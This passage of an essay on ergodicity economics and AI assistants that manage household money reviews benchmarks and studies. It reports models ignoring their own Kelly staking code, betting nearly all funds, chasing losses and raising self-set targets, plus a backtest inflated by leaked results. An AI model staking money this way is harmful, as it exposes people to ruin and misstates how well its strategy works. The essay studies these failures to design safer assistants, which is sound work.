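Peters and his colleagues have a better case when they object that expected utility theory does not specify the utility function. Peters and Adamou quote a review by four economists, who found that risk preferences estimated in one setting predict poorly in another. This is a problem for an assistant that has to estimate γ from a few of the person's choices. The growth rule doesn't require that estimate, but it does require a good model of how the person's wealth changes, which is also hard to find for many households.

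### Whether the growth rule can be tested

Toda calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience because he thinks it has produced few falsifiable predictions. The label seems too harsh for his own portfolio problem, where, as he acknowledges, researchers could test whether investors put a share (μ − r)/σ² of their wealth in the risky asset. That prediction is more specific than the one from expected utility, which, unless γ is known, is only that the share is proportional to (μ − r)/σ².

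Toda's criticism is more convincing for problems that involve spending. He describes a person who lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an uncertain income in each period, and must decide how much to spend and invest. A graduate student could solve this with standard methods, given a utility function and data on income and returns. Toda asks what growth maximisation would recommend. Taken literally, it would have the person spend nothing, since every dollar spent lowers the growth of wealth. An assistant needs to know what the money is for before it can advise anyone to fix the roof or retire.

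Peters and Adamou answer the general complaint about testability. Wealth dynamics come from a person's circumstances, so the theory fixes the utility function in advance. A change in those dynamics should then change how cautious the person appears to be, and if it doesn't, the theory is wrong. Their general formula also covers more than the two cases in earlier work, fixed and compounding stakes, but they do not solve the spending problem.

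### The Copenhagen experiment

Neuroscientists in Copenhagen tested this prediction in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021). As Peters describes the experiment, eighteen participants each started with about $150 and made 312 choices between pairs of gambles in each of two settings, for a total of 11,232 choices. In one setting the stakes were fixed, as with a coin that won $40 or lost $30. In the other the gambles compounded, as with the coin that doubled wealth or took away 70 per cent of it. A single decision could win or lose several hundred real dollars.

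The researchers then estimated each person's risk aversion in each setting, on a scale where 0 means a linear utility function and 1 means a logarithmic one. Peters had predicted values near 0 for fixed stakes and near 1 for compounding stakes. All eighteen people became more cautious when stakes compounded. Meder and colleagues report that preferences changed from roughly linear to roughly logarithmic, as they would if people maximised growth in both settings.

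The experiment had only eighteen participants, although all of them changed in the same direction. Peters acknowledges that they had only an hour to get used to each setting and that the experiment may have a flaw nobody has noticed. Toda points out that this experiment was the only experimental evidence in the 2019 paper, and that Doctor, Wakker and Wang had criticised it. Peters and Adamou now also cite a 2022 experiment by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues as support.

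A deeper difficulty is that the result may not distinguish the two theories. Peters assumes that under expected utility a person would appear equally cautious in both settings. That is true of someone who judges each gamble separately, but not of someone who looks ahead. Suppose a participant has logarithmic utility for the money they finish with, and each fixed-stake choice adds $5 on average, as in both of Peters's examples. They can expect to finish with about $1,700. Unless early losses brought them near zero, they would value a coin flip that wins $40 or loses $30 at roughly $4.50, close to its average of $5, and would choose almost as if their utility were linear. In the compounding setting, the same person would still judge each gamble by its average effect on the logarithm of their money.

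One fixed utility function with broad bracketing could therefore produce a similar change, so the experiment is weaker evidence against expected utility than Peters suggests. It doesn't follow that participants reasoned this way, and few people could do the calculation.

The result also depends on what people count as their wealth. Suppose a participant with $10,000 in savings is offered the doubling coin once, with $150 at stake. The coin is worth about $22 to them if they apply logarithmic utility to everything they own, but minus $34 if they apply it only to the $150. Participants whose choices looked logarithmic were apparently treating the experimental money as a separate account. They may have been bracketing narrowly, or they may have been sensibly protecting an account whose size determined all the later stakes.

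*Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (Price and Connaughton, 2023) shows that estimates of risk preferences from repeated gambles become less reliable as participants grow richer. The paper simulated artificial agents with different utility functions. Each agent chose repeatedly between a safe and a risky option, in games whose stakes ranged from fixed to compounding. At high enough wealth, agents with different attitudes to risk made the same choices.

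Someone can take a certain $3 or a coin flip that wins $40 or loses $30. A person with linear utility values the flip at $5 and takes it. A person with logarithmic utility and $150 in wealth values it at $1 and takes the $3. With $1,500, the same person values the flip at $4.59 and takes it, so their choice no longer shows whether their utility is linear or logarithmic. An assistant that tries to learn a client's attitude to risk from small purchases will face the same problem.

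Even if a perfect experiment of this kind showed how people choose, an assistant's designer would still have to decide whether the assistant should choose the same way on their behalf.

### Where the instructions differ

Both camps would tell an assistant to refuse to stake everything on the coin that gains 50 per cent or loses 40 per cent. The growth maximiser refuses because typical wealth shrinks. An expected-utility maximiser with constant relative risk aversion refuses if γ is above about 0.49, so someone with square-root utility (γ = 0.5) would narrowly refuse. Since that person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, they would also refuse a series of them. Both camps reject maximising average wealth when stakes compound, and both accept that the average is a good guide when a stake is a tiny part of what a person owns.

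They part company over large bets. Suppose a person with $50,000 is offered a single coin toss that wins $35,000 or loses $20,000.

| Rule | Value of the offer | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, with stakes treated as fixed | +$7,500 | Accept |
| Growth, with stakes treated as compounding | +$500 | Accept |
| Expected utility, γ = 2 | −$5,700 | Refuse |
| Expected utility, γ = 3 | −$10,000 | Refuse |

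The argument for growth is also weakest for an offer like this. Peters and Gell-Mann say their methods give little insight into a completely isolated gamble, though they think such gambles hardly exist because every result affects what a person can do next. The result of the $50,000 bet would do that too, but the person may never see another bet like it. Later bets of other kinds won't necessarily make up for a $20,000 loss, and an average over endless repetitions is little help with a one-time decision.

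For repeated compounding bets, an assistant can divide the growth-maximising stake by the person's risk aversion, γ. It will rarely know γ precisely. In the portfolio example, estimates between 2 and 4 give stakes between 77 and 39 per cent of wealth. That range is wide, but no stake in it requires borrowing, whereas the growth-maximising stake would require the person to borrow a sum equal to more than half their wealth.

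## Checking whether the AI assistant can manage the stakes

An assistant can calculate a sensible stake with one line of code. The calculation protects a person only if the assistant uses it for every bet, gives it a sound estimate of the edge and doesn't override the result after a loss. In experiments with simulated money, language models have failed at each of these.

### A season of football bets

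The most direct test is KellyBench, which the London company General Reasoning released in April 2026. An AI model starts with a bankroll and works through the 2023–24 English Premier League season one matchday at a time. It sees the bookmakers' odds, writes prediction software using past match data, places its bets and then receives the results. Its reward is the change in the logarithm of its bankroll, so Kelly stakes earn the highest expected score.

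Grady and colleagues ran five models through the season five times each.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 |

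Only three of the 25 runs made money. The losses came mainly from poor prediction. On the bets they placed, all five models estimated the chances less accurately than the bookmakers' odds did. In one Claude run, the software gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40 per cent chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, while the odds implied 12.5 per cent. A full Kelly stake on that estimate would have been 32 per cent of the bankroll, but the run used quarter Kelly and staked about 8 per cent. It lost that bet and two smaller ones on the same match, and was down 13 per cent after one day. Claude then rebuilt the software to rely more on the bookmakers' odds and finished the season almost level.

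Bad staking made the losses worse. In nine runs the model followed no systematic staking rule, and in seven it wrote Kelly code that it never used. Kimi, for example, wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function but couldn't format its commands properly and never ran it. It was about 16 per cent ahead when a garbled command staked 98 per cent of its money on Burnley against Luton, and the run ended in bankruptcy. In another run it staked everything on its final bet despite its own Kelly calculation. One of the bankrupt Gemini runs staked 38 per cent of its bankroll across thirteen bets on a single matchday and never recovered.

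The profitable runs were not always well managed either, so a developer should not judge a run by its final balance alone. Claude's best run relied on a trial on past matches that showed a profit of 9,858 per cent because results had leaked into the trial's data. Small stakes kept that mistake from being expensive. GPT-5.4's best run staked a flat 8 per cent of its balance, which had fallen from £220 to about £108 when a bet of £8.64 at odds of 10 paid £86.40. If that bet had lost and later stakes had shrunk in proportion, the run would have finished 28 per cent down instead of 34 per cent up.

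Runs in which the model kept updating its predictions lost 11 per cent on average, while runs in which it never updated them lost 70 per cent. The stronger models updated more often, so updating may not explain the whole difference. The result still fits the earlier advice to start with a small batch of bets and compare the results with the forecast.

### How far to trust the football results

The benchmark is harsh in two ways. The odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3 per cent, so a person with no special knowledge loses about 5 per cent of each stake on average. The rules also require at least one bet on every matchday. But a model can bet just a penny, and one penny bet on each of the 120 matchdays could lose at most £1.20 of the £220 bankroll, or about 0.5 per cent. A model with no edge could therefore have beaten all five averages in the table by betting pennies. In one run,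 GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no edge and bet pennies on 60 per cent of matchdays.

Grady and colleagues also gave two people a week each to build a strategy. One had two years' experience with football models and made 5.1 per cent over 39 bets. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3 per cent. Both did better than any model's average, but the first person's own probabilities implied a 38 per cent chance of losing money on those bets. One season isn't enough to show that people are reliably better than the models.

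Five runs are also too few to rank the models. *첨단 AI 모델들이 프리미어리그 경기에 베팅했더니···“모두 손실*, a South Korean newspaper report in Kyunghyang Shinmun on an earlier version of the study with three runs per model, puts Claude first with an 11 per cent loss and GPT-5.4 second with a 13.6 per cent loss. After two more runs of each model, GPT-5.4 was ahead of Claude. If the company kept the first three runs, the averages imply that GPT-5.4's two new runs were its best and its worst, and that both new Gemini runs went bankrupt.

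General Reasoning built the benchmark and wrote the paper, so it has an interest in showing that such tests are needed. Jacobs pointed out in *Study finds even the best AI models lose money betting on soccer* that the first version had not been peer reviewed. The models had probably seen the season's results during training, although that should have helped them. All five models now have successors, which the published results don't cover. The instructions may also explain some of the models' poor performance. When Claude received a checklist written by betting experts, it lost only 0.7 per cent on average over three runs.

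The results are therefore weak evidence of how much a current assistant would lose, but stronger evidence that a model can describe the right stake and still bet the wrong amount. A developer who only asked the model to explain its strategy would miss this error.

### When the model chooses its own stake

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested how models stake money when they don't have to make difficult predictions. They gave six language models $100 a game to play a simulated slot machine. Each play had a 30 per cent chance of winning, and a win paid three times the stake. A player therefore lost 10 per cent of the stake on average, and the Kelly stake was zero. The models could stop at any time. With a fixed stake of $10, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1 per cent of games, depending on the model. When they could choose any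 stake from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5 to 72 per cent of games.

This comparison let the models both choose their stakes and bet more, so it doesn't separate the two effects. A further test gave three of the models the same maximum stake in two versions, one where they had to bet the maximum every round and one where they could bet any amount up to it. On average, being able to choose raised the bankruptcy rate at every maximum from $10 to $70, by between 7 and 45 percentage points. Larger bets can't explain this, since the models could never bet more when they had a choice. When GPT-4o-mini could choose any bet up to $70, it bet only about $15 to $20 on average but kept playing for 17 to 20 rounds.

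Lee and colleagues then gave a small open model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, one more freedom at a time.

| Rule for the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% |
| Model picks once, up to $70 | 5% |
| Model picks every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model picks every round, up to $100 | 80% |

Raising the limit from $70 to $100 made little difference. The large increase came when the model could change its stake between rounds. Lee and colleagues attribute this to loss chasing, or betting further to win back lost money. Part of the increase may arise simply because a player who loses $70 of $100 can't make another $70 bet, while a player who can choose a smaller stake can carry on until the money is gone. In a related comparison, the same model placed a bet in only 56 of 100 games when the stake was fixed, so some of the difference also comes from games in which it never bet.

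There is still some evidence of escalation. In the main test, the models that could choose their bet size raised the share of their balance at stake by 58 per cent after a single loss. With fixed $10 bets, the share rose by 10 per cent, only because the balance had shrunk.

The models also handled profit targets badly. In a second game, where every investment lost money on average, asking the models to set their own target increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 per cent. They often raised the target as they played. The person should therefore set the assistant's limits, and the assistant should not be able to change them during a series of bets. The models in this study are old or small, and their play in a losing game is little evidence of how well they would size a favourable bet.

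Neither study followed real customers' accounts. Losses by agents managing real money would be more direct evidence, but a single reported loss is hard to interpret without knowing the customer's floor, the size of each stake and how many similar accounts avoided such a loss.

### How training can teach an agent to overbet

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train software to choose stakes. The software, called an agent, tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour to increase the average total reward. Baumann and colleagues explain in their 2026 tutorial why this can go wrong when gains and losses compound. The average covers many simulated runs, so a few enormous wins can outweigh ruin in all the others.

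With the compounding coin, which wins 50 per cent of the stake or loses 40 per cent, average wealth is highest when the agent stakes everything, but the Kelly stake is only 25 per cent. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested whether a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), would learn to overbet. They trained it on 100,000 games, then ran the trained agent 100 times for 1,000 tosses each. They repeated this with two other kinds of reward.

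| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | $0.00025 | $115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | $5,645 | $15,883 |
| Change in a function learned from data | $17,517 | $956,884 |

The agent trained to maximize average wealth had the lowest average in this test, because its average depended on wins too rare to appear in the 100 runs. Over a million runs, it averaged about $48,000, but almost every run still ended in ruin.

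The other two agents did far better, though both had medians below the $49,800 or so that a steady 25 per cent stake would give. Results also varied between training attempts, and agents with the altered rewards sometimes learned to stake nothing. The table therefore doesn't show that the learned function is better than the logarithm.

### Three changes to the training

The change in the logarithm of wealth works as a reward because the changes over any number of bets add up to the logarithm of final wealth minus the logarithm of starting wealth. An agent that maximises the average total therefore also maximises expected logarithmic utility. A developer can use changes in another utility function in the same way. For a person with constant relative risk aversion of 2, the reward would be the change in −1/W, where W is wealth. To protect a minimum level of wealth, the developer can apply the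 function only to the money above it.

If the developer doesn't know how wealth changes, the agent can estimate a suitable function from data. Baumann and colleagues tested one such method on the coin. The agent first records one complete run and measures how the typical squared change in wealth, v(x), depends on current wealth, x. It then builds a function whose slope is 1/√v(x), using a rule from Peters and Adamou that gives the logarithm for the coin, and trains on changes in this function. The function depends only on wealth, but a household's risk may also depend on whether someone has just lost a job.

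Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the ordinary reward and add a term for growth. Their agent maximises:

(1 − λ) × expected total reward + λ × long-run growth rate

The developer sets λ to a value from 0 to 1. When wealth compounds, its growth rate comes from the geometric mean of the factors that multiply it. For the coin with everything at stake, that mean is about 0.95. Sheng and Baumann approximate this for other kinds of reward by adding up N successive rewards, taking the Nth root of the total's absolute value and restoring the total's sign. Training with this method and λ set to 1 also produced a winning policy for the coin.

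The approximation penalizes large losses too lightly for someone near their floor. If N is 2, a total loss of $100 counts as −10 and one of $400 counts as −20, so a loss four times as large receives only twice the penalty. The method also assumes that the agent can eventually get from any situation to any other, which is untrue if ruin is permanent.

Temporal training keeps the same reward but changes the training games. The agent makes the same choice many times in one game, carries its wealth forward and learns from the whole path. Suppose it can keep its wealth unchanged or take a risk that multiplies it by either 1.5 or 0.6. An agent that maximises average wealth takes the risk only if the chance of loss is below about 56 per cent, while one that maximises growth takes it only below about 44 per cent. According to the tutorial, standard training produces the first behaviour, and temporal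 training moves the agent towards the second.

Temporal training works because very lucky paths are so rare in long games that they hardly affect what the agent learns. But the games may have to be very long. If an agent staked everything in 100,000 practice games of 100 tosses each, about 175 would still be the very lucky games that account for most of the average.

Researchers have tried all three methods only on simple problems such as betting on the coin, balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. A developer doesn't need to train an agent for a bet with known odds, because ordinary code can calculate the stake. The developer must still check the estimated odds and whether the assistant uses the code.

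### Testing the assistant before it handles money

A useful test follows the person's money through many simulated years and counts how often it reaches the floor. It can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the person's floor, the money they have above it, the choices expected in a year and the highest yearly chance of reaching the floor that they accept.
2. Simulate many years with the planned stakes, including bills and paydays. Record the lowest balance in each year as well as the final one.
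3. Repeat the simulation with a common shock that makes many choices lose together.
4. Repeat it with a smaller edge than the assistant has estimated, and then with both problems at once.
5. Run the complete assistant, with all its tools, through a sample of the same years and compare every stake with the one the rule prescribes.

Suppose a person has $2,000 above the floor, accepts a 1 per cent chance of reaching it, and faces a hundred of Samuelson's bets in a year with no other income or bills. As before, the shock has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, and when it does, the chance of winning each bet is only 10 per cent. In the test of a wrong edge, the assistant estimates the overall chance of winning at 50 per cent when it is really 36 per cent.

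| Chance of reaching the floor | $100 stakes | $50 stakes | $25 stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as the assistant expects | under 0.01% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 5% risk of the shock | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Wrong edge | 6.1% | 0.06% | practically zero |
| Both | 8.5% | 5.0% | 0.7% |

The full-sized stakes look perfectly safe under the original assumptions, but not when the tester changes them. Halving the stakes removes almost all the danger from a wrong estimate of the edge, but the shock would still cost about $3,500. Only the $25 stakes pass every test, but they reduce the average gain if nothing goes wrong from $5,000 to $1,250, and the person may prefer to build up more savings first.

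The tester can check the simulation software against an exact result for fixed stakes. If a loss costs one stake and the floor is k stakes away, the chance of first reaching it on bet n is k/n times the chance of being exactly k stakes down after n bets. With independent bets, adding the chances of first reaching the floor on each bet up to 100 should reproduce the table.

Running the complete assistant is slower than testing the staking rule alone. A model with a 45 per cent chance of ruin in each run would still complete five runs without ruin, as GPT-5.4 and Claude did, about one time in twenty. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance is below 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 runs with no failures, or 473 with one. One KellyBench run with GPT-5.4 cost about $2,000, so 299 would cost about $600,000. It is much cheaper to test the staking rule on many simulated years, then use fewer full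 runs to look for stakes that break the rule.

Another way to save money is to reuse recorded runs. Grady and colleagues built 50,000 artificial seasons for Claude by picking one of its five runs each time and drawing daily results from it at random. About a third of these seasons made a profit. Drawing days separately breaks up losing streaks, so a tester should draw blocks of consecutive days and add the common shocks. Reused runs also can't reveal kinds of mistakes the assistant didn't make in the original runs.

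Kimi's accidental bet was a mistake of that kind, and it appeared in one of 25 runs. Suppose an assistant made one such error every 25 years and staked all the money above the floor on one of Samuelson's bets. Half of those bets would lose, so this error alone would give the person a 2 per cent yearly chance of reaching the floor, twice what they accept. The developer can prevent this by having the payment system reject any stake above a set limit.

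## Deciding when to override a person's loss aversion

A person may turn down a bet that their assistant has sized correctly and checked for causes of loss it shares with their other bets. They may dislike losses, have a floor on their losses that the assistant doesn't know about, or doubt the stated odds. Overriding their loss aversion makes sense only when they simply dislike losses, because in the other two cases they may know something the assistant doesn't.

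### Finding out why someone refused

Someone refuses Samuelson's coin bet if each dollar lost counts more than twice as much to them as a dollar gained. But a person with no loss aversion might also refuse it. If they have only $90 above their floor, they should refuse whenever reaching the floor would cause more than $100 of further harm, such as late fees. They should also refuse if they think the chance of winning is below one in three.

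A preference learner is software that infers what people value from their choices. If it records only the stated odds and the sums at stake, it can explain a refusal only by loss aversion. Suppose half of an assistant's customers weigh losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains, and the other half care only about the average outcome. In each half, 20 per cent have too little money above the floor to take the bet and, independently, 10 per cent distrust the odds. All the loss-averse customers refuse the bet, and so do 28 per cent of the others. About 22 per cent of refusals then come from people with no loss aversion, all of whom the learner misclassifies as loss-averse.

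An assistant may mistake a customer's shortage of money for loss aversion, and more data won't correct this if the customer stays short. Ten refusals in a month may all have the same cause, but an assistant that treats them as separate evidence becomes more confident in its mistake. If it then corrects for the supposed bias, it will bet on behalf of the customers who can least afford to lose.

Economists have found a similar problem in insurance data. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) allows for differences in people's options that researchers can't observe, and finds that expected utility can then explain the data with much less risk aversion than many familiar models imply. Leaving out wealth and debts is a different omission, but a household that couldn't pay a $1,000 deductible also has fewer real options than the insurer offers.

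How often a person gambles can also be a misleading measure of their risk aversion, because people don't choose consistently. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that in standard models of choice with random noise added, a more risk-averse person sometimes picks the risky option more often. Suppose two people choose between a certain $20 and an even chance of $10 or $50, with the same amount of noise in how they compare utilities. If a person with relative risk aversion of 2 gambles 27 per cent of the time, a person with relative risk aversion of 4 will gamble almost half the time. For the second person, the options differ so little in utility that the choice is almost random.

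Questionnaires have their own problems. A common questionnaire, by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, lists ten choices between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the larger prize rises down the list, and someone who cares only about the average payoff switches to the riskier lottery at the fifth choice. Across the versions Holt and Laury ran, 56 to 81 per cent of people were risk averse. Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, replicated this pattern but attributed it to the formula that analysts assume when they interpret the answers. In their test, which needs no such formula, only one of 72 people fitted the economic model of risk aversion.

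An assistant can learn more by changing one feature of the offer at a time. The table shows how a person with only one of the three reasons to refuse would respond to the coin bet.

| Changed offer | Dislike of losses | Hidden floor | Doubt about the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same bet at a tenth of the size | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| A coin that the person supplies | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
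| A hundred bets, settled together at the end | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

For the earlier $60 laptop warranty, the assistant can ask whether an $800 repair bill this month would leave the person unable to pay rent. It can also ask how many laptops in twenty they expect to fail. If they say three, they are right to buy the warranty by their own estimate, because it would save them $120 in repairs on average. The assistant should then compare its failure data with their reasons for that estimate. It can also ask whether they would go without warranties on all their appliances for a year and judge only the total. A person may have several reasons for wanting the warranty, and answers to hypothetical offers don't always match real choices, so small real decisions are a useful check.

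### Why a designer might ignore the dislike

Even if the answers show that the person simply dislikes losses, a designer may have reason to accept the bets. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to one of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first, and would have an even chance of saving three people or nobody at the second. Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the first.

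A designer might instead have to set one policy for a hundred independent emergencies of this kind. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5 per cent. It is about 0.04 per cent, the same as the chance of an overall loss on the hundred coin bets. She considers the safe policy unreasonably cautious for the designer. The coordinator and the designer can choose differently without inconsistency, because the coordinator faces only one emergency.

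Thoma also describes a self-driving car that has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one person if it stays in its lane and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two if it changes lanes. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in the lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. Thoma assumes that the cases are independent, but they would not be if every car shared software with the same fault.

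She doesn't conclude that the designer's view should always win. If designers copy people's caution, the total result will almost certainly be worse. If they don't, companies or regulators take over decisions that people used to make for themselves, on a matter where reasonable people disagree. Users then live with the results of choices they would have refused. A cautious user can't regard this as a fair bargain, because the policy doesn't improve the odds in their case.

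Her examples involve rare, very high-stakes decisions. In a footnote, she accepts that people who face a risk very often may have reason, for their own sake, to be risk-neutral about each instance. That footnote is more relevant to a household assistant than the rescue centre example, because a person who makes 300 small choices a year has a large set of their own to consider.

Even a person whose caution goes beyond ordinary expected utility may accept such a set. In Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, people can give extra weight to worse results. For example, they might multiply any improvement on the worst result by the square of its probability. An even chance of saving three people is then worth 0.75 lives, which is less than saving one for certain. But if they apply the same rule to the hundred emergencies together, the risky policy is worth about 142 lives, compared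 with 100 for the safe one. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues more generally that for people who judge whole courses of action, Buchak's theory leads to nearly the same choices as expected utility.

### From many users to one

A developer with many customers might use Thoma's argument to justify ignoring their caution about money. Suppose a million customers each have a 99 per cent chance of gaining $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $50,000, which would ruin them. The average gain is $490. The total gain will almost certainly be within $15 million of $490 million, and about 10,000 people will be ruined. Having more customers makes both totals easier to predict but doesn't reduce each person's 1 per cent risk of ruin.

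The rescue centre's designer wants to save as many people as possible, so a good result in one emergency makes up for a bad result in another. But $1,000 in one customer's account doesn't pay another customer's rent. The $490 is an average across customers, and no customer receives it unless the winners compensate the losers.

If each winner paid $510 into a fund that gave every loser $50,490, everyone would gain exactly $490. This is insurance, which divides the risk as Samuelson recommended. The fund must be able to collect the money and pay the losers before they suffer lasting harm. Without such a fund, a developer can't use some customers' gains to justify ruining others.

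The offer's value also depends on how the developer combines customers' attitudes. If losses count 2.5 times as much as gains, the offer is worth minus $260 to each customer, or minus $260 million in total. If the developer instead applies that weight to the customers' combined result, the offer is worth almost $490 million, because an overall loss is practically impossible. Only the first calculation respects each person's own attitude to risk, an ideal that Mogensen discusses in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*.

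When an assistant pools one person's choices, that person both receives the gains and bears the losses. Later gains can therefore make up for earlier losses, as long as the person can still take the later bets. Someone who accepted the $50,000 risk every year for thirty years would have a 26 per cent chance of ruin. An assistant should therefore pool a person's small risks but exclude the $50,000 risk.

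### A representative or a tool

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for Rethink Priorities, compares two ways to design an AI assistant. A proxy represents the user and copies their attitude to risk. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool largely sets its attitude to risk, and the user chooses among such tools after seeing their past results.

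Two diners, Nate and Kate, illustrate the role of risk attitudes. Both value one restaurant more than twice as highly as another, but the better one takes no reservations, and each has a 50 per cent chance of getting in. Nate takes the chance, while Kate prefers a guaranteed table at the other restaurant. A proxy would choose differently for each of them, but a tool that maximised average value would send both to the better restaurant.

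Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) distinguishes three views about whose attitude should count. To see how they differ, suppose one treatment would certainly shorten a patient's life by two years, while another has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18 years. The second has a smaller average loss, 1.8 years, but the patient prefers the first.

| View | What the decision-maker must do | Choice for this patient |
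|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Use any reasonable attitude to risk | Either treatment |
| Required | Use one prescribed attitude, such as risk neutrality | The second, if neutrality is required |
| Deferential | Use the patient's own attitude | The first |

Thoma suggests that someone may have a stronger duty to defer to another person when making a choice the other person would ordinarily make. An assistant that buys a customer's insurance is making such a choice, but a health official who decides which treatments to fund is not.

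People often don't defer to others' preferences when they choose for them. Thoma cites a meta-analysis which found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little relation to the choices they made on others' behalf. Developers who train an assistant on such choices therefore can't expect it to learn deference.

Clatterbuck and her colleagues link the choice between proxy and tool to why a person is cautious. Suppose an adviser secretly makes a very risky bet with a cautious client's savings and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. If the client was cautious only to protect their money, they have lost nothing they value. If the client dislikes having their savings put at risk, the adviser has harmed them even though the bet made money.

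Loss aversion can involve both discomfort at losses and concern about ruin. If the person agrees, an assistant can spare them much of the discomfort by reporting one total each quarter. It must still warn them at once when their money approaches the minimum they need to keep.

### When the person's attitude is unknown

A new assistant can't defer to a person's attitude to risk if it hasn't learned what that attitude is. For such cases, *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) proposes choosing as if the person had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In Buchak's example, a driver finds that the back seat belts in a carpool are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off without repairing them, but doesn't need permission to arrive late because of the repair, even if every passenger would have preferred to take the risk.

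Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missed gains can harm people too. A client whose adviser is too cautious loses the chance of a better return and may reasonably complain. Anyone who assumes that this harm matters less than exposing the client to a loss is already being risk averse. A designer who doubts that caution deserves priority therefore won't find Buchak's rule persuasive.

The result also depends on how many choices the assistant considers together. Someone who squares probabilities, as in the rescue example, values one coin bet at minus $25 but a hundred of them together at about $4,150. If the assistant applies Buchak's rule to each bet separately, it rejects all hundred, though even this cautious person would accept them as a package. The designer should therefore apply the rule to a year's choices together and to any large choice by itself.

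A developer who sets one default for many people needs a further argument. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that Buchak's wider theory of how to distribute benefits among people can recommend choices that everyone affected would rationally reject. This doesn't refute the rule for one person, but it is a reason to let users change a cautious default.

### What refusing good bets costs

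Suppose an assistant finds 300 independent gambles in a year that each offer an equal chance of winning $20 or losing $10. Refusing them all costs the person $1,500 a year on average, or $45,000 over thirty years. If they start the year with more than $3,000 above the floor, they would stay above it even if they lost every gamble, so refusing gives them almost no protection.

Clatterbuck and colleagues make a similar case about retirement saving. A person who always picks the safest investment will very probably retire with less than someone who accepts some risk. They reproduce a comparison, published by the investment firm Charles Schwab, of what $10,000 in 1970 would have become by 2014.

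| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Final value | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

The conservative investor ends with less than half as much as the aggressive one. Someone who fears losing money this year may also fear being poor at seventy, so an assistant that defers to the first fear may neglect the second. Financial advisers often avoid this problem by asking clients to choose among whole portfolios instead of approving each investment.

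However, the comparison covers only one period of history, in which stocks did well. According to the subtitle of The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?*, Samuelson showed why time horizons "matter less than commonly thought". Over a longer horizon, an overall loss is less likely but can be larger.

A hundred favourable bets can be much riskier than a hundred of Samuelson's. Clatterbuck and her colleagues also discuss a coin-toss bet that wins $1,000 or loses $750. The average gain is $125, but a hundred independent tosses still have a 6.7 per cent chance of an overall loss, and the worst possible result is a loss of $75,000. An assistant shouldn't tell a cautious person that repetition makes this bet safe.

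### Whether loss aversion protects people from ruin

A designer might leave loss aversion alone, hoping it protects people from ruin. In *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, Collins notes that many people decline bets like the coin flip that gains 50 per cent or loses 40 per cent. He suggests this may show some wisdom, but adds that economists can explain it by ordinary risk aversion.

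Someone who weighs losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains would decline that coin, but they would do so at every stake, including the 25 per cent of wealth that gives the fastest growth. They would also stake everything on a coin that wins $270 or loses $90 for every $100 staked, although typical wealth would fall by about 39 per cent a toss. When the chances are even, their choice depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so they would refuse to risk $10 to win $20 but would risk $10,000 to win $30,000, even if losing $10,000 meant eviction.

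Loss aversion's effect on insurance choices depends on whether the person counts the premium as a loss. The loss-averse shopper who buys the laptop warranty doesn't count its $60 price as one. If flood insurance costs $1,200 a year and protects against a 1 in 200 annual chance of losing $200,000, a homeowner who sees both the premium and the damage as losses gives them the same extra weight, so loss aversion doesn't affect the choice. They decline because the average damage is only $1,000 a year. A loss-averse person may therefore insure a laptop they could replace and leave their house uninsured. Other tendencies, such as exaggerating small chances, may still lead them to buy the flood insurance.

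Loss aversion can also disappear after losses. Suppose a person starts with $500 above the floor, loses $300 and still measures gains and losses from where they started. Winning $200 now reduces a loss, so it counts 2.5 times as much as an ordinary gain, and they accept the coin bet. But they have only $200 left above the floor, so under the earlier rule for protecting it they should stop. Several players in Haghani and Dewey's coin game raised their bets after losses.

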